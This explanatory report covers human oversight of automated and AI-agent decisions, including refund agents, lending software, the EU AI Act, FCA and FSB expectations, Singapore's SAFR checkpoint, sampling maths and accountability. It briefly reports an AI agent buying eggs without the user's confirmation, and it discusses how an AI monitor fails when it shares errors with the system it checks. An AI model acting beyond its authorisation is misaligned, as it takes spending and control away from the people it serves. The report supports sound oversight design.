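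California's new rules on automated decisions about consumers and workers, including hiring and dismissal, apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover decisions in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more useful than requiring "meaningful" involvement, because an investigator can check each part. For instance, a reviewer who has access only to the software's score cannot have analysed other information, so her involvement would not count. The employer would then have to notify workers and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

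In Britain, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the software without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). The sample is small, but the finding suggests that some employers count a recruiter as involved when the software has already rejected most candidates.

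### The customer

Wrongly refusing a £38 refund for a cracked lamp may be too minor to count as a significant decision under data protection law. The customer can still rely on consumer law, which makes a shop responsible for what its AI agent does, as Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, first published its advice on AI agents in March 2026. It tells businesses to have a human in the loop who is "actively checking that the AI agent is making correct decisions" (CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026)). In its example of an agent that processes refunds, the CMA asks only that someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the exchanges with customers. The shop can therefore let the agent refund the lamp at once, without a person's approval, and check a sample of cases later.

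The CMA doesn't say how large the sample should be or how often "regularly" is. If the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and the clerk reads 400 of them, she covers 4 per cent. That might be enough if she knows refund law and concentrates on refusals. The CMA wants the reviewer to check that decisions reflect the customer's request, the time limits and the amounts due, and the business to correct the agent quickly if they don't. Businesses that break consumer law risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

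Legal 500 reports that the CMA updated this guidance on 30 October 2026. On the same day, the CMA issued a joint statement with three other regulators, including the FCA and the ICO, about agents that shop or make payments for their users. The regulators said an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The shop would still owe the lamp's buyer her refund if she had her own agent deal with the shop's agent.

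None of these rules gives customers a general right to speak to a person. Spain created one in a December 2025 law that gave companies a year to adapt. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, and it sets a target of answering 95 per cent of requests for a person within three minutes on average. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in 2025 would let callers ask for a human agent.

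The right to reach a person is limited because that person might not have the authority to change anything. An employee can meet the three-minute time limit by answering promptly and reading out the chatbot's refusal, without doing anything about the customer's cracked lamp.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rule on human oversight, but as of December 2026 it doesn't yet apply to the clerk. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires designers to help overseers stay aware of it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

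Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The high-risk category also includes systems for hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, monitoring their performance, and assigning tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The software that rated the warehouse worker would probably be covered. Software that chooses a robot's route would not be, at least not as a worker-management system, and neither would C.H. Robinson's agent when it prices a truckload for a furniture maker.

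These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The clerk's bank therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 for its lending software until December 2027.

Under Article 14, her screen would have to show more than the word "refuse", and she would need training and a working override button. But the bank could provide all of this and still give her 54 seconds per case. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so a regulator could object that this is too little time, although the bank could reply that the Act sets no minimum.

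Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people. Lawmakers assumed that a system's risks would be fairly stable after deployment and that each company's role would be clear. A freight agent that chooses its own tools and passes work to another company's agent fits neither assumption. The three also point out that the Act does not necessarily classify agents as high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on what a company intends them to be used for. An agent that handles refunds could therefore have more freedom than the credit model but face far less regulation.

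### What financial supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are less interested in whether one decision had a person behind it than in whether the bank controls the whole process.

The European Banking Authority has called for people to check AI's work at several points, and gave credit assessment as an example. Suppose the software misreads a payslip, records an income of £1,300 instead of £2,300, and correctly calculates from that figure that the applicant can't afford the loan. A clerk who sees only the final calculation will find nothing wrong, but someone who compares a few payslips with the recorded incomes could catch the error at the start. The authority's Ruta Merkeviciute also wants more human controls for more complex models, so that banks can explain the results (The Business Times). These were remarks in an interview and are not legally binding.

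The FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice are not binding either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that they include 20 brief case studies and create no new requirements. But they cover tools that staff use to support their own decisions, so the bank can't avoid the FCA's attention by pointing out that the clerk makes the final decision.

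The FCA is more sceptical of human review than many of the lawmakers. It warns that manual checks can create false comfort while faults in the model remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). A firm that depends on someone stepping in to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or its use (Mondaq, 2026). For example, if the clerk reverses a dozen refusals a day because the software ignores overtime, the bank should fix the overtime rule so that applicants don't depend on her noticing every time.

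The FCA also expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have enough expertise to challenge an AI system and the authority to intervene. It wants firms to define in advance when a case must go to a person, and it holds senior managers personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers (2026). Its incident-reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms might then have to report a fault that would have caused thousands of wrong refusals if a clerk hadn't caught it. Such reports would give the FCA some of the evidence about oversight that firms don't publish.

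In the United States, bank regulators also focused on the model in SR 11-7, guidance they issued in 2011. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to get the models changed. A clerk who sees one applicant at a time and can't change the model would not have met this standard, however carefully she read the files. The challenge had to come from somebody who could find, for instance, that the model underestimates the income of everyone who works overtime.

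### Would careful review cost too much?

Firms object that human review is slow and expensive, and some doubt that a person can approve everything an agent does.

Suppose the clerk costs the bank £40,000 a year and works 220 days. At 400 cases a day, her review costs about 45p per case. If she took five minutes over each, she could handle only 72 a day, and each review would cost £2.53. The bank would also need five or six clerks to get through her current caseload. For a £10,000 loan on which the bank expects to earn £800, an extra £2 is not a serious obstacle. For a £38 refund, £2.53 is about 7 per cent of the refund, so it makes more sense to check a sample.

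The objection that human review is too slow is strongest for decisions that the laws mostly don't cover. A shop needs an answer about a card payment within seconds, but declining one payment will rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the AI Act's rules for credit systems exclude fraud detection. Freezing an account for a week is more serious, but the bank could let the software freeze it at once and have a person review it the same day. The bank would still need an exception under the GDPR for the initial freeze.

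### Is a rubber stamp enough?

Critics object that companies can satisfy the rules at very little cost by appointing a nominal reviewer, which, as Ben Green warned, gives false reassurance.

In Europe, a token human review doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, but someone has to discover that the review was a token one. The nurse's letter from the bank may look the same whether the clerk spent 12 minutes on her file or two seconds. The Uber case doesn't show whether a company would be fined if its clerk approved everything, because the regulator found that no person was involved in Uber's decisions.

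A regulator could ask for the bank's records of what the clerk opened, how long she spent on each refusal and how often she changed one. These records would expose the worst cases, such as 400 approvals in ten minutes, but they would not prove that her review is good. Testing whether she catches planted errors would give better evidence, although none of these rules requires a bank to do so.

### Does any rule set staffing levels?

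None of these rules sets a ratio of reviewers to decisions or limits how many cases one reviewer can handle. A bank could double the clerk's workload to 800 cases a day without breaking a numerical limit, though it would be harder to defend her review as meaningful.

The AI Act requires a minimum number of human reviewers for certain systems that identify someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers specified a number where they thought a mistake would be serious enough, but they didn't do so for decisions about credit or dismissal.

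The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the effects of their automated decisions. National authorities or courts will have to decide what is sufficient. Uber could argue that a few reviewers are enough for 126 removals a year, while a regulator might also count every temporary suspension.

Spain's three-minute target indirectly sets a staffing level. If 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes on average, six employees could handle them all, provided the requests were evenly spaced. If the requests arrive at random, the company needs nine employees to answer 95 per cent within three minutes. With eight, about 13 per cent of customers would wait longer. A similar deadline for contested loan refusals would force a bank to employ enough reviewers, but it would also encourage them to hurry. The cheapest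 way for the bank to meet the deadline would be to have reviewers confirm every refusal.

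## Can other safeguards replace human review?

A bank can let software approve millions of card payments without anyone reading them if something else limits the damage when the software is wrong. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation report from June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls real-time human monitoring of AI agents impractical as firms use more of them. The main alternatives stop different failures:

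| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on value or number | One huge mistake, or a long run of small ones | Wrong refusals |
| Delays | Harm that somebody notices in time | Harm that nobody looks for |
| Automatic halts | A sudden change in what the system does | Faults present from the first day |
| Checks before an action | Actions that break a written rule | Wrong actions that obey every rule |
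| A second system | Errors that only the first system makes | Errors that both make |
| Sampling | Frequent errors | Rare, severe errors |
| Appeals | Errors that somebody contests | Errors that nobody notices or minds |
| Incident reports | A repeat of a known failure | The first failure |

### Limits and delays

A shop that limits each refund by its AI agent to £50 could also add a daily cap. If the agent normally refunds £8,000 a day, the payment system could cap the total at £12,000, which would limit how much a faulty agent could pay out in a day. But in early January, when customers return £15,000 worth of presents a day, the same cap would block £3,000 of genuine refunds each day. A lower cap would reduce the possible losses further but block more genuine refunds.

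The FSB suggests that one or two people should approve agents' transactions above a certain value. With a threshold of £5,000, an agent paying a £12,000 invoice could avoid approval by sending three payments of £4,000. A limit on the weekly total to each recipient would catch this. The FSB also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems altogether, but a person would then have to send the money.

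A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. British payment firms can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A customer tricked into sending £6,000 may realise it the next morning, while the bank still has the money. But the same delay could make an honest customer miss the deadline for a house deposit. A delay also achieves nothing if nobody uses the time, for example if a freight broker holds every booking for 20 minutes but checks none of them.

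### Automatic halts

Stock markets have tested automatic controls for longer than most industries. In 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers with exchange access to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker has to control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

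The rule requiring controls was already in force when Knight Capital's router sent its unwanted orders, so having the rule doesn't guarantee that the controls work. Citigroup's hard limits did block more than half of its trader's mistaken order, but nobody can say how much money this saved, because the trader would presumably have cancelled the larger order too.

A circuit breaker stops trading across a whole market. In the United States, trading in all shares normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It pauses again at 13 per cent and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent pause was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the pauses seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. This is encouraging, but the group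 had no identical market without pauses to use as a comparison.

In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the mechanism. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the breaker could close the market, which made a closure more likely. The two thresholds were so close together that the first pause left little room for prices to settle.

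Pausing trading in individual shares can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in several hundred shares and funds, which made it hard for investors to work out what some of the funds were worth.

A shop can use a simpler version. Suppose its agent normally makes 40 refunds an hour, and the payment system halts it if it reaches 80 in an hour. A fault that produces 1,000 refunds an hour will trigger the halt in about five minutes, but one that produces 60 an hour will never trigger it. A halt also won't help the nurse whose lender ignores overtime, because the lender's software has refused people like her at the same rate since it was installed.

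### Singapore's checkpoint

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of financial and technology companies. The paper proposes an automatic checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the checkpoint's four parts.

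Suppose a tile maker's bank lets an agent pay his suppliers, and the agent wants to send £9,000 to a clay merchant. It first produces a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, such as an invoice. The checkpoint looks the agent up in a register to confirm its identity. It then retrieves the relevant rules from a *controls repository*, which can include the law, the bank's policies and the tile maker's own instructions. A *disposition engine* compares the payment with those rules and picks one of four outcomes:

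- deny the payment
- escalate it to a person
- carry it out automatically
- carry it out but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe"

Finally, an audit log records the decision in a form that makes later tampering evident.

If the tile maker's instructions allow payments of up to £10,000 to known suppliers, the £9,000 payment goes through. If the merchant's bank details changed yesterday, a sensible rule would escalate it. But suppose the agent misread a £900 invoice as £9,000. The payment is still below the limit, the supplier is genuine, and the agent has recorded a plausible reason, so the checkpoint will stop the payment only if another rule compares it with the original order.

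A bank can build the checkpoint into its agents or install a gateway that intercepts their requests to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway works with agents the bank already has, but an intercepted request may contain only the amount and the recipient, so the gateway could have less evidence to assess than a built-in checkpoint.

Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others supplied examples of SAFR in use, including payments and document review for wealth managers. These examples show that companies can apply the framework, but good public evidence that it has reduced their losses is hard to find.

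SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to expect questions about it in inspections, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its conversations with the firms it supervises. That seems prudent, though a bank could follow SAFR perfectly and still have bad rules in its repository. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo similarly told The Business Times that firms will have to show that such controls are effective and that a person is genuinely accountable for them.

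### Software that watches software

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task and can make a mistake in any of them. The FSB therefore expects that firms will sometimes need a second AI system to monitor the first. The monitor might compare each payment with past ones, or reread the documents to see whether it reaches the same answer.

The main weakness of an automated monitor is that it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 errors a month and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. Now suppose both use the same language model, and 300 of the errors come from a payslip format that the model always misreads. The monitor catches none of those and 90 per cent of the other 700, so 370 errors remain. A test that left out that payslip format would still show a catch rate of 90 per cent.

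Certavixx Technologies, responding to the FSB's consultation, warned that this problem can arise when the two systems share models, data or other dependencies. The FSB says that comparing one model's output with another's is most useful when the two use different data or methods. The second method can be very simple, like the daily count of records that Metro Bank eventually introduced.

Research on automated monitors is promising but mostly comes from tests. *From Tasks to Teams*, a 2025 paper, tested a method for detecting unsafe behaviour by groups of agents on financial, online shopping and transaction tasks, using six AI models. It reports that the method raised few false alarms on safe runs and found hazards that ordinary performance scores missed, such as agents acting on out-of-date information. These results don't show how much money a bank would save.

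### How many cases should a firm sample?

A firm can also have people read a random sample of finished cases. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, this has to be 5 per cent or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when errors are rare

If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, *p* is effectively halved and the sample has to double.

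| Error rate | Sample if reviewers notice every error | Sample if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

At three minutes each, 299 cases take 15 hours to review and 30,000 take 1,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for a reviewer who reads for six hours a day.

The required sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the firm makes, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. A lender with 10 million decisions needs to read 299 cases, the same number as a lender with 100,000, so large firms can find common errors by reviewing a very small share of their decisions.

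However, checking a sample corrects very few errors directly. If the smaller lender gets 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of those errors. The benefit comes from finding out why those errors happened and fixing the causes for everyone else.

Sampling works badly for rare, severe errors. Suppose a bank makes a million transfers a year and loses £2 million through 100,000 errors of £20 each. A random sample of 29 transfers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the bank instead loses the £2 million in a single transfer to a fraudster, a sample of 30,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the money has already gone. Reviewing every transfer above £1 million before it leaves would be far more useful.

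Random sampling can also miss an error concentrated in a small group. Suppose software wrongly refuses one in 100 applicants who are paid in cash, and they make up one in 50 of all applicants. These errors then affect one in 5,000 applicants overall, so the lender would need a random sample of about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it samples only applicants paid in cash, 299 are enough, but somebody first has to suspect a problem in that group.

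### Appeals and incident reports

Appeals direct reviewers to cases someone thinks are wrong, so reviewers can find errors much more efficiently than by checking a random sample. But if a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, ten of them appeal and reviewers uphold eight of the appeals, 92 people remain wrongly refused. As with sampling, the lender can help the others by looking for the cause of the errors it finds. If one of the eight is the nurse with the overtime, the lender can search its records for everyone else the overtime rule excluded.

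Incident reports can do the same across firms. Five banks that use one supplier's model might each see three odd refusals and dismiss them as bad luck, while a regulator that receives all 15 could see a pattern. Mills recommends that the FCA and other authorities consider a shared plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, with agreed roles and rehearsals. Such a plan would help contain a failure that had already started, but it would do less for faults that no firm recognises as incidents, such as an overtime rule that works as its author intended.

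### Sorting decisions by risk

Firms don't need to use every safeguard on every decision. Mills expects financial firms to sort tasks into tiers, automating more of the work that is routine and easy to reverse, and putting stronger controls on actions that involve a lot of money or matter to a customer. Depending on the tier, a person might approve an action in advance, supervise the work as it runs, or review only the exceptions.

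He warns that human review weakens when reviewers are overloaded, and tiers let a firm save reviewers' attention for the cases that need it most. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly calls for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, in its framework for AI agents. The FSB adds that a firm's board could forbid some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

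Applied to the earlier examples, the tiers might look like this:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A £38 refusal: automate, sample and allow appeals | A £38 refund: automate within limits |
| **High stakes** | A frozen account: let software act, with a person's review the same day | A £200,000 transfer: require approval first |

It is difficult to decide who should judge the stakes. A shop may classify a wrong £38 refusal as trivial because it costs the shop nothing, while the customer may need the money for food. "Easy to reverse" can also mislead. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal in a minute, but it won't unless somebody reports the error, and by then the nurse may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

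Many low-stakes decisions can also add up to a high-stakes one. If a firm judges each £2 charge separately, it will put every charge in the lowest tier, even if a faulty rule adds the charge to three million accounts and takes £6 million. A firm should also set the tier by how much one fault could cost in total before anyone noticed.

### Accounts for agents

Some proposals would limit the accounts agents use, so that the limits apply no matter who built the agent. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton suggests that regulators could require people to register accounts (or "wallets") controlled by agents. Regulators could also cap how much those accounts spend, restrict what the money is spent on, flag unusual activity, and prepare to cut off agents in an emergency. These are his own views, not the Bank's policy.

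He argues that payments are a good place for such controls because they are easy to measure and mostly pass through a few large companies, which already have to block criminals and people under sanctions. Regulators could also relax the controls later if fears about agents prove exaggerated.

Denton gives a minor example of an agent exceeding its authority, in which a Washington Post journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist to confirm. A $20 spending cap would have prevented this, but a register would not have. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, but Denton argues that they would usually have to exchange it for ordinary money eventually, and that regulators could watch those exchanges.

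It would be harder to make people who operate agents register. If a customer gives an agent the password to their ordinary account, the bank may not know that an agent is using it. According to Mills, the UK has no register of people who operate agents, and a firm contacted by an agent can't tell it from an impersonator. Payment companies and business software suppliers are developing their own ways to identify agents, but these systems don't work together.

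Mills wants agents to carry a mandate that a firm can verify, with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it. For example, a customer could authorise her agent, until the end of March, to move up to £5,000 into any savings account that pays at least half a percentage point more. Her bank could check each transfer against those terms without contacting her. But if it isn't clear who pays when the agent makes a mistake, Mills expects the bank to ask her to confirm every step, so the agent would save her little effort.

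### Who answers for the decision?

The argument against case-by-case review is strong for card payments, which are too fast and too numerous for people to check one by one. The software company Akka quotes a passage from SAFR stating that the volume and speed of agents' decisions make traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible". Breeden has expressed similar doubts. The argument is much weaker for loans, where a careful review costs only a few pounds and the bank may simply be unwilling to pay for it.

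The main objection to removing the reviewer is that a person harmed by the software may find that nobody is responsible. IMDA warns that when several parties build and run an agent, accountability is spread among them. The nurse's lender could blame the supplier of its model, and the supplier could blame the lender's overtime rule.

Someone usually remains legally responsible for an automated decision. Mills points out that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them, but the firm and its senior managers stay accountable for what the systems do. The FSB takes the same view, even when machines do most of the monitoring. Under the American rule on brokers' orders, software checks every order and a named chief executive certifies the checks.

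But a senior manager can be accountable for a lending system without knowing anything about the nurse. Devin argues in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that general controls don't always show why a firm was justified in relying on a particular output. A log showing that her application went through every required check wouldn't help her, because the faulty overtime rule was one of the checks.

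The nurse needs someone at the lender who can read her payslips, explain the refusal and change it. That person doesn't have to approve every application in advance, and a clerk who approves refusals after two seconds isn't doing this job. The lender could replace the clerk with limits, samples and automatic checks, and lose little. But if nobody there has the time and authority to reopen a case, the nurse may not get the loan even if she is right about her overtime.
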